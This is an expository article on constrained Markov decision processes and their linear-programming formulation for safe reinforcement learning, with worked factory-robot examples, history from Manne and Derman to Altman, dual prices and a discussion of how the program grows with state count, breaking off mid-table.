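# Linear programming for safe reinforcement learning under constraints, and why it scales poorly

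## Markov decision processes, safety constraints and linear programs

A constrained Markov decision process models a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance, with a limit on some measured harm. The aim is to find the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward while keeping the harm below the limit. Linear programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, can compute this rule exactly if the model is known and small enough to write out in full. Researchers have used it for this purpose since about 1960. It later became one of the main tools of safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act by trial and error without doing unacceptable damage.

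### A robot with two speeds

In a simple example, a factory robot is either working or broken. While it works, a controller can run it fast or slowly. Running it fast produces more parts but breaks it more often. A broken robot produces nothing and spends one step under repair.

| State | Action | Chance of being broken at the next step | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Fast | 0.10 | 2 | 0 |
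| Working | Slow | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | Repair | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table without its last column is a complete Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* describes the situation at one step, and an *action* is something the controller can do there. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The *reward* is the quantity the designer wants to accumulate. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Under this assumption, a robot that has run fast all week is no more likely to break on its next fast step than one that has just been repaired. If this is unrealistic, the designer has to include accumulated wear in the state, and each such addition multiplies the number of states.

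A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A robot's policy could be to always run fast, or to toss a coin for its speed at every step. To compare policies, we add up the rewards over a *horizon*, the number of steps that count, which may cover a single shift or be infinite. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. With that factor and an infinite horizon, a robot that starts in working order earns a total discounted reward of 18.3 on average if it always runs fast and 9.9 if it always runs slowly.

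When the dynamics are known, finding the best policy requires only calculation. In reinforcement learning the dynamics are unknown, so a program has to learn from the outcomes of its own actions or from records of someone else's. This changes the safety problem, because a program that experiments may cause the harm its designer wants to prevent.

### Why safety gets its own limit

In the example, a designer who can tolerate an average of 0.5 discounted broken steps cannot get it by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each step the robot spends broken. With any penalty below about 11.5, the best policy is to always run fast, and the discounted number of broken steps averages 0.83. With any penalty above that, the best policy is to always run slowly, and the average drops to 0.09. At that threshold, both speeds and every random mixture of them score equally well, so solving the penalized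 problem does not identify the mixture that meets the limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the learner behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the learner may fail to learn anything. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) gives one reason for the second failure, which is that a heavy penalty can keep the learner from exploring enough. Even a large penalty does not prohibit unsafe behaviour. If the penalty is 100 points per collision, a policy that collides once still scores better whenever the collision leads to more than 100 points of extra reward.

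Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the complaint to deep learning as a whole. A penalty coefficient sets how much of one quantity to trade for another, whereas the original requirement specified a level for one of them. The coefficient also has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the units and scale of everything else in the objective. In one of their examples, searching for the coefficient that would leave a neural network with half its connections took seven full training runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, while anyone can see a change to a stated limit.

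A *constrained* MDP (CMDP) keeps two accounts instead of one. Alongside the reward, each state-action pair carries a cost, as in the last column of the table, and the designer sets a limit *d*. Writing J for an expected total under policy π, the problem is:

maximize J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d.

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. Ray and colleagues describe the CMDP as the de facto standard in constrained reinforcement learning. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing risk further is not useful, and a threshold expresses this directly.

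Ramirez and colleagues favor constraints but accept penalties for soft preferences. They also grant that in convex problems, which include linear programs, a correct coefficient exists under which the constrained optimum also solves the penalized problem. In the robot example, however, someone still has to find that coefficient, and even then it leaves a tie for the optimum. Ray and colleagues address the more basic objection that constraints only move the specification problem, since a designer can misdescribe a cost as easily as a reward. They reply that a rule against striking people should carry over from one task to the next better than a reward for assembling a particular product. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture, and a policy that respects a limit on the wrong quantity may still be unsafe.

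### Average harm, the chance of failure, and no failure at all

An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average total cost over many runs. Individual runs may go well over the limit as long as others stay far enough under it. A *failure-probability constraint* limits the chance that a run ever enters an unsafe state. Suppose two policies each run for 1,000 shifts. The first causes one breakdown in each of 100 shifts, and the second causes ten breakdowns in each of 10 shifts. Both average 0.1 breakdowns per shift, but the first fails in 10% of shifts and the second in 1%.

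Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, write out both forms and point out that they are not equivalent. There is a one-way connection, however, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out as a theorem:

probability of ever being unsafe ≤ expected number of unsafe steps.

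Every run that fails has at least one unsafe step, so the average number of unsafe steps per run is at least the share of runs that fail. A limit on expected unsafe steps therefore also limits the failure probability, but it can be far too strict. A limit of 0.05 would rule out the second policy above, although that policy fails in only 1% of shifts. The inequality also requires an undiscounted count. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the total, so a policy that fails late in every run could meet the limit. If the model ends each run at its first failure and counts that failure once, without discounting, the expected count equals the failure probability.

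The probability of failure depends heavily on the horizon. The slow robot has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, so its chance of at least one breakdown is 63% over 100 steps and 100% over an infinite horizon. A small limit on the chance of *ever* failing makes sense only if the run ends or the robot can reach a way of operating with practically no risk.

The strictest requirement is that the limit hold at every step with probability 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives engineering examples: a robot arm may suffer irreversible damage if it exceeds its torque limit once, a car must always keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and a drone must stay within its permitted altitude band. No policy for the factory robot meets this requirement, because even running slowly sometimes causes a failure. Wachi and colleagues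 note that where such a policy exists, it usually earns less reward.

Algorithms also differ in when safety holds. Some satisfy the constraint throughout training, while others guarantee it only after learning has converged. A robot that learns on a factory floor needs safety during training, but one that learns in simulation does not.

### Two meanings of "probabilistic guarantee"

Two kinds of uncertainty in these problems are easy to confuse. One is chance in the world, which an MDP represents in its transition probabilities. The other is lack of knowledge, which more data reduces. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a car. Applying the same force to the car does not produce exactly the same speed every time, and no realistic amount of measurement will remove that variation. But if the car's mass is known only to lie between 950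 and 1,050 kilograms, weighing the car would narrow the range. Both kinds are present when the transition probabilities are themselves known only roughly.

A safety guarantee can be exact even when outcomes depend on chance. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) assume that the safety-relevant dynamics are known and require that the agent reach an unsafe state with probability at most *p*. If *p* is 0.01, an average of up to one run in a hundred may reach an unsafe state even if no one has made a mistake.

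When the dynamics come from data, a second probability appears. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fixed set of recorded transitions and put an interval around each estimated transition probability. If the data contain N trials of an action in a state, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

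η = √( ln(2/δ′) / 2N ),

where δ′ is the accepted chance that this one interval misses the true value. They divide a total allowance δ equally among all the possible transitions, so that every interval is correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

The factory robot has five possible transitions. Splitting δ = 0.1 equally among them allows each an error probability of 0.02. After 100 observed fast steps the margin is 0.15, so an estimated breakdown chance of 0.10 is compatible with a true chance of 0.25. After 10,000 steps the margin is 0.015, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. The method then computes safety for the worst probabilities inside the intervals. This gives a *confidence guarantee*, meaning that the safety statement holds unless the data were unrepresentative, which happens with probability at most δ.

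A learned policy can come with both a δ and a separate limit on the chance of a safety violation. Galesloot and colleagues set δ to 0.1 in all their experiments, and cap the chance of a violation at 0.2 in three small problems and at 0.01 in a maze game with about 118,000 states. The cap applies to each action and covers the risk from the present state onward, assuming the safest available actions follow. It ignores risk already taken, so it is weaker than a cap on the probability of failure over the whole run.

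Even a cap on the failure probability of a whole run can guarantee less than it appears to. If a policy's failure probability is at most 0.01 with 90% confidence, the data may be misleading with probability 0.1, and if they are not, the run may still fail with probability 0.01. Before the data are collected, the procedure therefore guarantees only a failure probability of at most 0.11, nearly all of which comes from the chance of misleading data. Repeated policy updates also lower the confidence. In the analysis by Mestres and colleagues, each update uses freshly sampled runs and the allowed error probabilities add up, so a thousand updates at 0.0001 each leave 90% confidence. Even then, the policy meets its constraint only to within a margin, which shrinks as the number of samples grows and the bias in the estimates falls.

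### Linear programs and value iteration

A *linear program* (LP) is the problem of maximizing a linear function of several variables under linear equalities and inequalities. Suppose the robot's manager has an eight-hour shift to divide between x hours of fast running and y hours of slow running. Fast running earns 2 per hour and causes 3 units of wear. Slow running earns 1 and causes 1 unit. The robot can take 12 units of wear per shift. The program is:

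maximize 2x + y subject to x + y ≤ 8, 3x + y ≤ 12, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

On a graph, each inequality rules out one side of a straight line, leaving a polygon with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (2, 6) and (0, 8). The plans at these corners earn 0, 8, 10 and 8. The best plan is two hours fast and six hours slow.

Checking the corners is enough because the objective is linear. From any point inside the polygon, one can move to an edge without lowering earnings. Along an edge, earnings change at a constant rate, so one of its two ends is at least as good as every point between them. The same argument holds with more variables, when the polygon becomes a many-sided solid. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner along edges that do not lower the objective.

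The solution also shows how much relaxing a restriction would help. Raising the permitted wear by one unit, to 13, lets the best plan earn 10.5, which is 0.5 more. This gain per unit is the restriction's *Lagrange multiplier*. If the restrictions contradict one another, the polygon is empty and no plan satisfies them all, which is useful to learn before building anything.

The older standard method for MDPs is *value iteration*. It guesses the total reward obtainable from each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Starting from zero, the first pass gives the working robot a value of 2 and the broken one 0. On the second pass, fast running is worth 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) = 3.62 and slow running 2.78, so the working state gets 3.62. The values climb toward 18.3 for the working state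 and 16.5 for the broken one, and each pass cuts the largest remaining error by at least a tenth. The method copes with large models because its updates are simple and local.

In this basic form, though, value iteration maximizes a single total and picks the best action in each state separately. A limit on total cost makes these choices depend on each other, because how often the robot may run fast now depends on how much of the allowance it will use later. A linear program handles such limits easily, since each is one more inequality. It has one variable for every state-action pair in the model, the expected number of visits to that pair, so the factory robot needs three. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore call the approach efficient for problems of moderate size but not directly applicable to large-scale ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that methods with strict safety guarantees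 have often relied on linear programming and have scaled poorly for that reason. What does a designer gain by writing a safe-control problem as a linear program, and what limits the use of this approach?

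## 1960 to 1999: constrained decision problems become linear programs

Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, gave the linear program one variable for each state-action pair, equal to the joint probability of that state and that decision. In the published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), he applied the idea to inventory control and suggested only that the technique "may turn out to be an efficient alternative" to dynamic programming, which includes value iteration. Manne's program maximizes the long-run average reward per step. According to Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, d'Epenoux introduced the program for discounted rewards in 1960, and de Ghellinck published an average-reward program the same year.

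Without side constraints, these programs gave the same kind of answers as dynamic programming. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note in the same 1960 journal issue as Manne's article, proved that Manne's program always has an optimal solution with one fixed action per state. The linear form has an advantage when the designer adds a limit. Cyrus Derman showed in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) that linear programs yield the optimal rules for several control problems, and his 1970 textbook included a chapter titled "State-action frequencies and problems with constraints". Kallenberg regards that chapter as the starting point for constrained MDPs. As an example of their use, he describes an inventory manager who minimizes total costs while keeping the shortage below a given number.

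### Counting discounted visits

The discounted program is the easiest to derive. For a policy π, the *occupancy measure* gives each state-action pair its expected discounted number of visits:

x(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here γ is the discount factor, and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. Since the system is in one state and takes one action at each step, the entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the sum is 10.

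Expected totals are linear in these numbers. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, prove this in three lines for runs of fixed length, and the same steps work with discounting. The expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards at each step. At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all pairs, of r(s, a) times the probability of being at that pair. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over time leaves each r(s, a) multiplied by x(s, a):

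J_reward(π) = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) and J_cost(π) = Σ c(s, a) x(s, a),

with both sums running over all state-action pairs. The totals are not linear in the action probabilities themselves. If the robot runs fast more often, it earns more per working step, but it also has fewer working steps. Visit counts already include this second effect.

The counts cannot take arbitrary values, because the controller can visit a state only by starting there or by arriving from somewhere else. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The start contributes μ(s) to the count for s. An arrival at step t requires some pair (s′, a′) at step t − 1, followed by a move to s. Each arrival comes one step after the visit that led to it, so it counts for γ times as much. Adding up over all steps gives one equation for each state:

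Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′).

This is *flow conservation*: the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The complete program, for costs c_1 to c_K with limits d_1 to d_K, is:

maximize Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

- flow conservation for every state s
- Σ c_k(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d_k for every cost k
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Borkar's *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes* describes the step as recasting an intrinsically dynamic problem as a static one over a convex set of measures, so the unknowns no longer depend on time.

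Many papers multiply every x(s, a) by 1 − γ, so that the entries add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. The limits must then be multiplied by 1 − γ too. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) and the paper by Kushwaha and colleagues both print the scaled program with unscaled limits. With a discount factor of 0.9, a limit of 1 should become 0.1, so using the program as printed would make the limit ten times too loose.

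### From visit counts back to a policy

A solution of the program is a list of visit counts, and a controller needs a rule for acting. The rule comes from dividing each count by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′).

If a state has 3 discounted visits with one action and 1 with another in the solution, the policy takes the first action there with probability 0.75. If a state has no visits, the formula does not apply and the policy can take any action. Jiang and Ye choose one uniformly at random.

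It remains to show that this policy really produces the counts from which it came. Write y(s) for the total visits to state s. Under the recovered policy, x(s, a) = y(s) π(a | s), so flow conservation becomes

y(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P_π(s | s′) y(s′),

where P_π(s | s′) is the chance of moving from s′ to s under π. There are as many equations as states, and they have only one solution. If there were two, their difference would have to equal γ times itself after one step of the dynamics. One step only redistributes the difference among the states, so its total size cannot grow, and multiplying by γ makes it strictly smaller unless it is zero. The policy's true visit counts satisfy the same equations, so they must be y. Every feasible point of the program is therefore the occupancy measure of a stationary policy.

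The argument also covers policies whose actions depend on the whole history. The visit counts of such a policy still satisfy flow conservation, so they form a feasible point, and some stationary policy has the same counts. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and costs. In a discounted problem, a designer can ignore policies with memory without lowering the expected reward or raising the expected costs.

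### The robot's best policy under a limit

Suppose the factory robot now earns more and breaks more often than in the first example. Running fast pays 10 and breaks it with probability 0.2. Running slowly pays 6 and breaks it with probability 0.05. The repair step, the working start and the discount factor of 0.9 are the same as before, and the expected discounted cost must not exceed 1. The program has three variables:

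maximize 10 x_fast + 6 x_slow

subject to

- working: x_fast + x_slow = 1 + 0.9 (0.8 x_fast + 0.95 x_slow + x_broken)
- broken: x_broken = 0.9 (0.2 x_fast + 0.05 x_slow)
- limit: x_broken ≤ 1
- all three variables ≥ 0.

Adding the first two equations confirms that the three counts sum to 10. If the robot always runs fast, x_slow is 0 and the equation for the broken state gives x_broken = 0.18 x_fast, so x_fast is 10/1.18, or 8.47. If the robot always runs slowly, the calculation is the same with 0.045 in place of 0.18.

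The best policy mixes the two speeds to use the full limit, since always running fast would exceed it and always running slowly would leave much of it unused. Setting x_broken to its limit of 1 leaves x_fast + x_slow = 9, and the equation for the broken state becomes 0.18 x_fast + 0.045 x_slow = 1. Substituting x_slow = 9 − x_fast gives 0.135 x_fast = 0.595, so x_fast is 4.41 and x_slow is 4.59.

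| Policy | Fast steps | Slow steps | Broken steps (cost) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 8.47 | 0 | 1.53 | 84.7 |
| Always slow | 0 | 9.57 | 0.43 | 57.4 |
| Best within the limit | 4.41 | 4.59 | 1.00 | 71.6 |

Dividing 4.41 by 9 gives the policy: whenever the robot is working, run it fast with probability 0.49 and slowly otherwise.

Two equations in three unknowns leave a line segment of feasible points, with the two constant-speed policies at its ends. The limit cuts the segment, and the optimum lies at the cut. In larger problems the feasible set is a many-sided solid called a polytope. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes the safe policies in the same way, as the part of this polytope that remains after each cost limit cuts some of it away.

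### Why dynamic programming fails under a shared limit

Value iteration can treat each state separately because of Bellman's principle of optimality: the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the present state, whatever has happened so far. This principle can fail when there is a limit on the total.

Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to depot A with probability 0.9 and to depot B with probability 0.1. At either depot, the robot can stand idle, which earns no reward and causes no damage, or work hard. Hard work at A earns a reward of 5 and causes 1 unit of damage. Hard work at B earns 100 and causes 10 units. Expected damage must not exceed 1. Hard work yields 5 units of reward per unit of damage at A and 10 at B, so the best plan is to work hard at B and stand idle at A. This plan has an expected damage of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and an expected reward of 0.1 × 100 = 10.

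The robot's best plan changes if it solves the problem again after reaching its depot, with the same limit of 1. At A, hard work causes exactly 1 unit of damage and is the best choice. At B, the limit allows hard work only a tenth of the time. Averaged over both depots, this robot also causes 1 unit of expected damage, but it earns only 5.5. The plan that was best at the start is not the best at either depot, so optimizing each depot separately against the same limit cannot find it.

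Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the *only* optimal policy of a constrained problem can violate Bellman's principle in this way. Haviv treated this as a drawback of limiting expected frequencies, and noted that constraints on each individual run avoid it. If no run were allowed to cause more than 1 unit of damage, the robot would work hard at depot A and stand idle at depot B. This plan remains optimal at both depots, but it earns only 4.5. Whether the inconsistency is a defect depends on what the limit stands for. It makes sense for a company that budgets for damage across a fleet, but not for someone standing next to the robot at depot B.

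Efroni and colleagues point out that once a constraint matters, an algorithm can no longer work backward from the end of the run and pick the greedy action in each state. The linear program avoids this problem because it solves for all the visit counts at once.

### Why the best policy may toss coins, and how often

In the robot problem, neither constant speed is best, so the optimal stationary policy has to randomize. This happens with only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomization with several. Of the policies that always use one speed, only the slow one meets the limit, and choosing the speed by coin toss at each working step earns 25% more.

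The amount of randomization has a strict bound, which follows from counting. With n variables, a corner of the feasible set is a point where n independent constraints hold with equality. If the model has S states and K cost limits, flow conservation supplies at most S of these equalities and the limits at most K. All the others must have the form x(s, a) = 0. At most S + K variables can therefore be positive at a corner, and some corner is always optimal. Every state that the policy visits needs at least one positive variable, for the action taken there. This leaves at most K extra actions in the whole model. (States without visits do not loosen the bound, because their flow equations reduce to 0 = 0.)

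The robot has two states and one limit, so at most three variables can be positive at a corner. All three are positive in the solution, and the extra action is the second speed. Without the limit, at most two could be positive, one per state, which is why an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy without randomization. A model with a million states and three limits needs at most three actions beyond one per state. A solver that stops at an optimal point between corners may return a policy with more randomization than necessary.

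Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that the bound also holds for discounted problems with infinitely many states, provided that the states can be numbered and some policy meets the limits. For long-run averages, Keith Ross had shown in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) that a problem with K limits never requires randomizing in more than K states, if every fixed policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

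A policy that randomizes in only a few states can still require many coin tosses, since the robot tosses a coin at every working step. In an earlier paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), Feinberg and Shwartz constructed optimal policies in which the number of limits bounds the total randomization along any run. The robot needs only one toss, made before the first step, which selects "always fast" with probability 0.52 and "always slow" otherwise. The average number of discounted breakdowns is 0.52 × 1.53 + 0.48 × 0.43 = 1, and the visit counts are the same as before. As Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum note, policies with equal occupancy measures have equal totals for every reward function. The two ways of tossing the coin therefore correspond to the same solution of the linear program. They differ for the people around the robot, because with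 a single toss 52% of robots always run fast and average 1.53 discounted breakdowns, well over the limit.

### Long-run averages and Altman's 1999 book

Early researchers worked mostly with the average reward per step, for which constraints were harder to handle. Derman showed that a stationary policy is optimal if every fixed policy settles into one recurring set of states. Derman and Arthur Veinott removed that restriction in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972) by using Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which splits a suitably structured linear program into smaller ones. Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg gave an algorithm for the general case in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984), and found that the optimal policy may have to change over time as well as randomize.

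One of Kallenberg's examples shows why. A system starts in state 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 4/16, 3/16 and 9/16. State 2 earns 1 per step and has no exit. From state 1 the controller must move to state 2 or 3, and in state 3 it can stay or move to state 2. The long-run share of time in state 2 must not exceed one half. If the controller never leaves state 3, the share is at most 7/16. If it leaves with any fixed positive probability at each step, the system eventually reaches state 2 and the share is 1. To reach exactly one half, it must leave state 3 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never again, which no stationary policy can do.

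Kallenberg calls the general algorithm unattractive in practice because listing all the deterministic policies takes a prohibitive number of calculations. Discounted problems don't require this listing, since they always have a stationary optimal policy if any policy meets the limits. Later work on safe reinforcement learning mainly uses discounted totals or runs of fixed length, where the theory is simplest, even though a long-run average would often describe the application better.

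Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought these results together. The first part, which covers finitely many states, characterizes the occupancy measures and the combinations of expected totals that policies can achieve. It then identifies simple classes of policies that always contain an optimal one, which reduces the control problem to a linear program. The later parts extend the theory to infinite sets of states and actions. The publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as minimizing delays and losses while maximizing throughput. These are network engineering objectives, and researchers applied the theory to safe reinforcement learning later.

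Derman's chapter predates Altman's work on constrained MDPs by 29 years, and the discounted linear program is older still, though recent papers, including the one by Jiang and Ye, sometimes credit Altman with introducing constrained MDPs. Altman contributed a unified theory that established when the linear program and the control problem have the same optimum, so later authors could cite the result instead of proving it again.

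### The dual program and the price of a breakdown

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the original program maximizes the achievable reward, and the dual finds the same value by minimizing an upper bound on that reward.

To obtain an upper bound, put a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost. A policy that meets the limit d has J_cost ≤ d, so

J_reward ≤ J_reward − λ J_cost + λ d.

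The right-hand side is the policy's total with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, plus a credit for the full allowance. It cannot exceed the best penalized total that any policy achieves, plus λd. Finding that best total is an ordinary MDP without constraints, which dynamic programming can solve. For the robot, a price of 0 gives a bound of 84.7, which is what always running fast earns. A price of 20 lowers the bound to 74.2, while a price of 40 is too high and gives 80.2. The dual program finds the price with the lowest bound:

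minimize Σ μ(s) v(s) + Σ λ_k d_k

subject to

- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − Σ λ_k c_k(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every pair (s, a)
- λ_k ≥ 0 for every cost k.

The variable v(s) bounds the penalized total obtainable from state s. It must be at least as large as what each action yields immediately plus the discounted value of what follows. With one λ for each limit and one v for each state, the robot's dual has three variables:

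minimize v_working + λ

subject to

- fast: v_working ≥ 10 + 0.9 (0.8 v_working + 0.2 v_broken)
- slow: v_working ≥ 6 + 0.9 (0.95 v_working + 0.05 v_broken)
- repair: v_broken ≥ −λ + 0.9 v_working
- λ ≥ 0.

At the optimum, all three inequalities for the actions hold with equality, and solving them gives v_working = 46.67, v_broken = 17.04 and λ = 24.96. The objective is 46.67 + 24.96 = 71.63, the same as the reward of the best policy. The two optima are always equal for a finite linear program that has an optimum. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives conditions under which they are also equal in more general problems, where they can differ. Because they are equal here, a reader can check that 71.63 is the best possible reward by putting the dual values into the three inequalities, without solving either program.

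The multiplier λ is the rate at which the best reward falls as the safety limit tightens. It is about 25 per unit for limits between 0.43 and 1.53. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 therefore increases the best reward by about 2.5, to 74.1, and lowering it to 0.9 reduces the reward by the same amount. Above 1.53 the robot can always run fast, so the limit no longer matters and λ is zero. Below 0.43 no policy meets the limit.

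At λ = 24.96, both speeds are worth exactly 46.67 in the working state, a tie like the one in the first robot example. The multiplier λ alone therefore does not determine the policy, and only the visit counts show how to divide the time between the speeds. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, used such ties to solve problems with one limit on a long-run average. As λ rises, the limited average under the best penalized policy never increases. One can therefore solve the unconstrained problem at different values of λ, using only dynamic programming each time, until the average drops from above the limit to below it, and then mix the two policies on either side of the drop with a biased coin. Safe-learning algorithms that adjust λ during training apply the same idea less exactly.

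How large a limit's Lagrange multiplier can be depends on how much room the limits leave. A problem is *strictly feasible*, or satisfies Slater's condition, if some policy stays strictly below every limit. With one limit, if such a policy has slack b, the multiplier is at most the difference in reward between the best policy and this one, divided by b. Always running slowly leaves a slack of 0.57 and earns 14.2 less than the best policy, so the multiplier is at most 14.2/0.57, or about 25. In this example, the multiplier equals the bound. Jiang and Ye assume strict feasibility because bounded multipliers limit how much errors in an estimated model can change the computed reward.

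### What the program guarantees

The guarantee for the discounted program applies to models with finitely many states and actions, provided the transition probabilities, rewards, costs and starting distribution are correct. If the program has a solution, the recovered policy keeps every expected discounted cost at or below its limit, and no other policy that does so achieves a higher expected reward, even if it uses the full history. If the program has no solution, no policy can meet the limits. Most methods in safe reinforcement learning cannot prove that a set of limits is impossible to meet.

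The guarantee depends on the starting state. If the robot starts broken, the same policy has an expected cost of 1.9, with 1 from the first step and 0.9 from the remaining steps. Even if the robot ran slowly from then on, the total would be 1.39, so no policy could meet a limit of 1 from that state. Kallenberg notes that constrained problems generally have no single policy optimal from every starting state, which is why the starting distribution appears in the program. A limit that holds at the start of a run therefore may not hold for the rest of the run once something has gone wrong.

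Errors in the estimated dynamics cause errors in the expected cost. If the true chance of breaking at high speed is 0.25 instead of 0.20, the policy computed above has an expected cost of 1.18, which violates the constraint, and this can't be seen from the solution. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, established conditions under which small changes in the costs, the transition probabilities or the discount factor have only small effects on the optimum. When the constraint has little slack, a small error can leave the problem with no solution. With a limit of 0.44, running slowly is just safe enough if it breaks the robot 5% of the time. If the true figure is 6%, the lowest achievable cost is 0.51, which is over the limit. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*,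 point out that a learner that treats its current estimates as the truth can face an infeasible program for arbitrarily long periods.

The linear program doesn't specify an action for states that its solution never visits. This is harmless if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the real system may reach one of these states. The controller then follows whatever default the programmer chose, which the safety calculation doesn't cover. A sensible designer would make that default a cautious action instead of a random one.

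Costs have to measure the relevant harm over the period that matters. Under the robot's optimal policy, an expected discounted cost of 1 corresponds to about 11 broken steps in the first 100, because discounting gives little weight to most of them. A reader could therefore mistake the limit for "one breakdown".

Finally, the limit applies to the average over runs, so individual runs can exceed it. In about 1.5% of runs, the robot breaks on its first step and again on its first step after repair, which already brings the total to 0.9 + 0.73 = 1.63. That variation is ordinary bad luck. The two-depot example is worse because the program selects a plan that causes no damage in 90% of runs and 10 units, ten times the limit, in the other 10%. This plan is optimal because concentrating the damage at depot B earns the most. A designer who cannot accept 10 units in a single run needs a different constraint,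 such as a limit on the probability that a run exceeds 1 unit.

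## 1980s to 2026: how large the program gets and what it costs to solve

The factory robot's program has three variables, few enough to solve by hand. The guarantees hold for any finite model, but many safety problems produce programs too large for a computer to store or solve.

### Counting variables, constraints and coefficients

For a model with S states, A actions in each state and K cost limits, the discounted program has S × A nonnegative variables, S flow equations and K inequalities. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 3 limits, that makes 10,000 variables and 1,003 constraints. The dual has S + K variables and one constraint for each state-action pair. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) gives the counts for K = 0.

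A solver also has to store the coefficients. The variable x(s, a) appears in the flow equations of state s and every state that action a can lead to from s. If each action has b possible successors, the flow equations contain at most S × A × (b + 1) nonzero coefficients, and the limits add at most K × S × A. With 5 successors per action, the example has up to 90,000 nonzero coefficients. If every action can lead to every state, the flow equations alone have S² × A, or 10 million. A program is called *sparse* if few of its coefficients are nonzero and *dense* if many are.

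Without discounting, the program is usually larger. In runs of fixed length H, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, so each step needs its own variables. The program then has H × S × A variables and H × S flow equations, so a horizon of 100 increases the 10,000 variables to a million. The increase is smaller for long-run averages. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) uses the general average-reward program, which has two unknowns for each state and two inequalities for each state-action pair. Some methods for unknown dynamics need a variable for every possible transition.

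Many useful programs are small by these standards. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes the program Arizona used to plan maintenance on 7,400 miles of highway. It minimized spending while limiting the share of roads in poor condition. Each variable was the share of roads that were in a given condition and received a given treatment, so the program's size depended on the number of conditions, about 120, not the mileage. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe and colleagues, 2010) describes a system for collecting overdue taxes in New York State. It grouped taxpayers into segments and used linear programming to assign collection actions within the limits of staff time. Both designs kept the program small by treating many roads or taxpayers as interchangeable.

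### How the number of states explodes

Designers usually describe a state by features, such as whether a door is open or a battery is low. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so n such features give 2ⁿ states. The table assumes 10 actions per state, 10 possible next states per action, and 12 bytes to store each coefficient and its position.

| Yes-or-no features | States | Variables | Memory for the flow coefficients |
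|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 1.4 megabytes |
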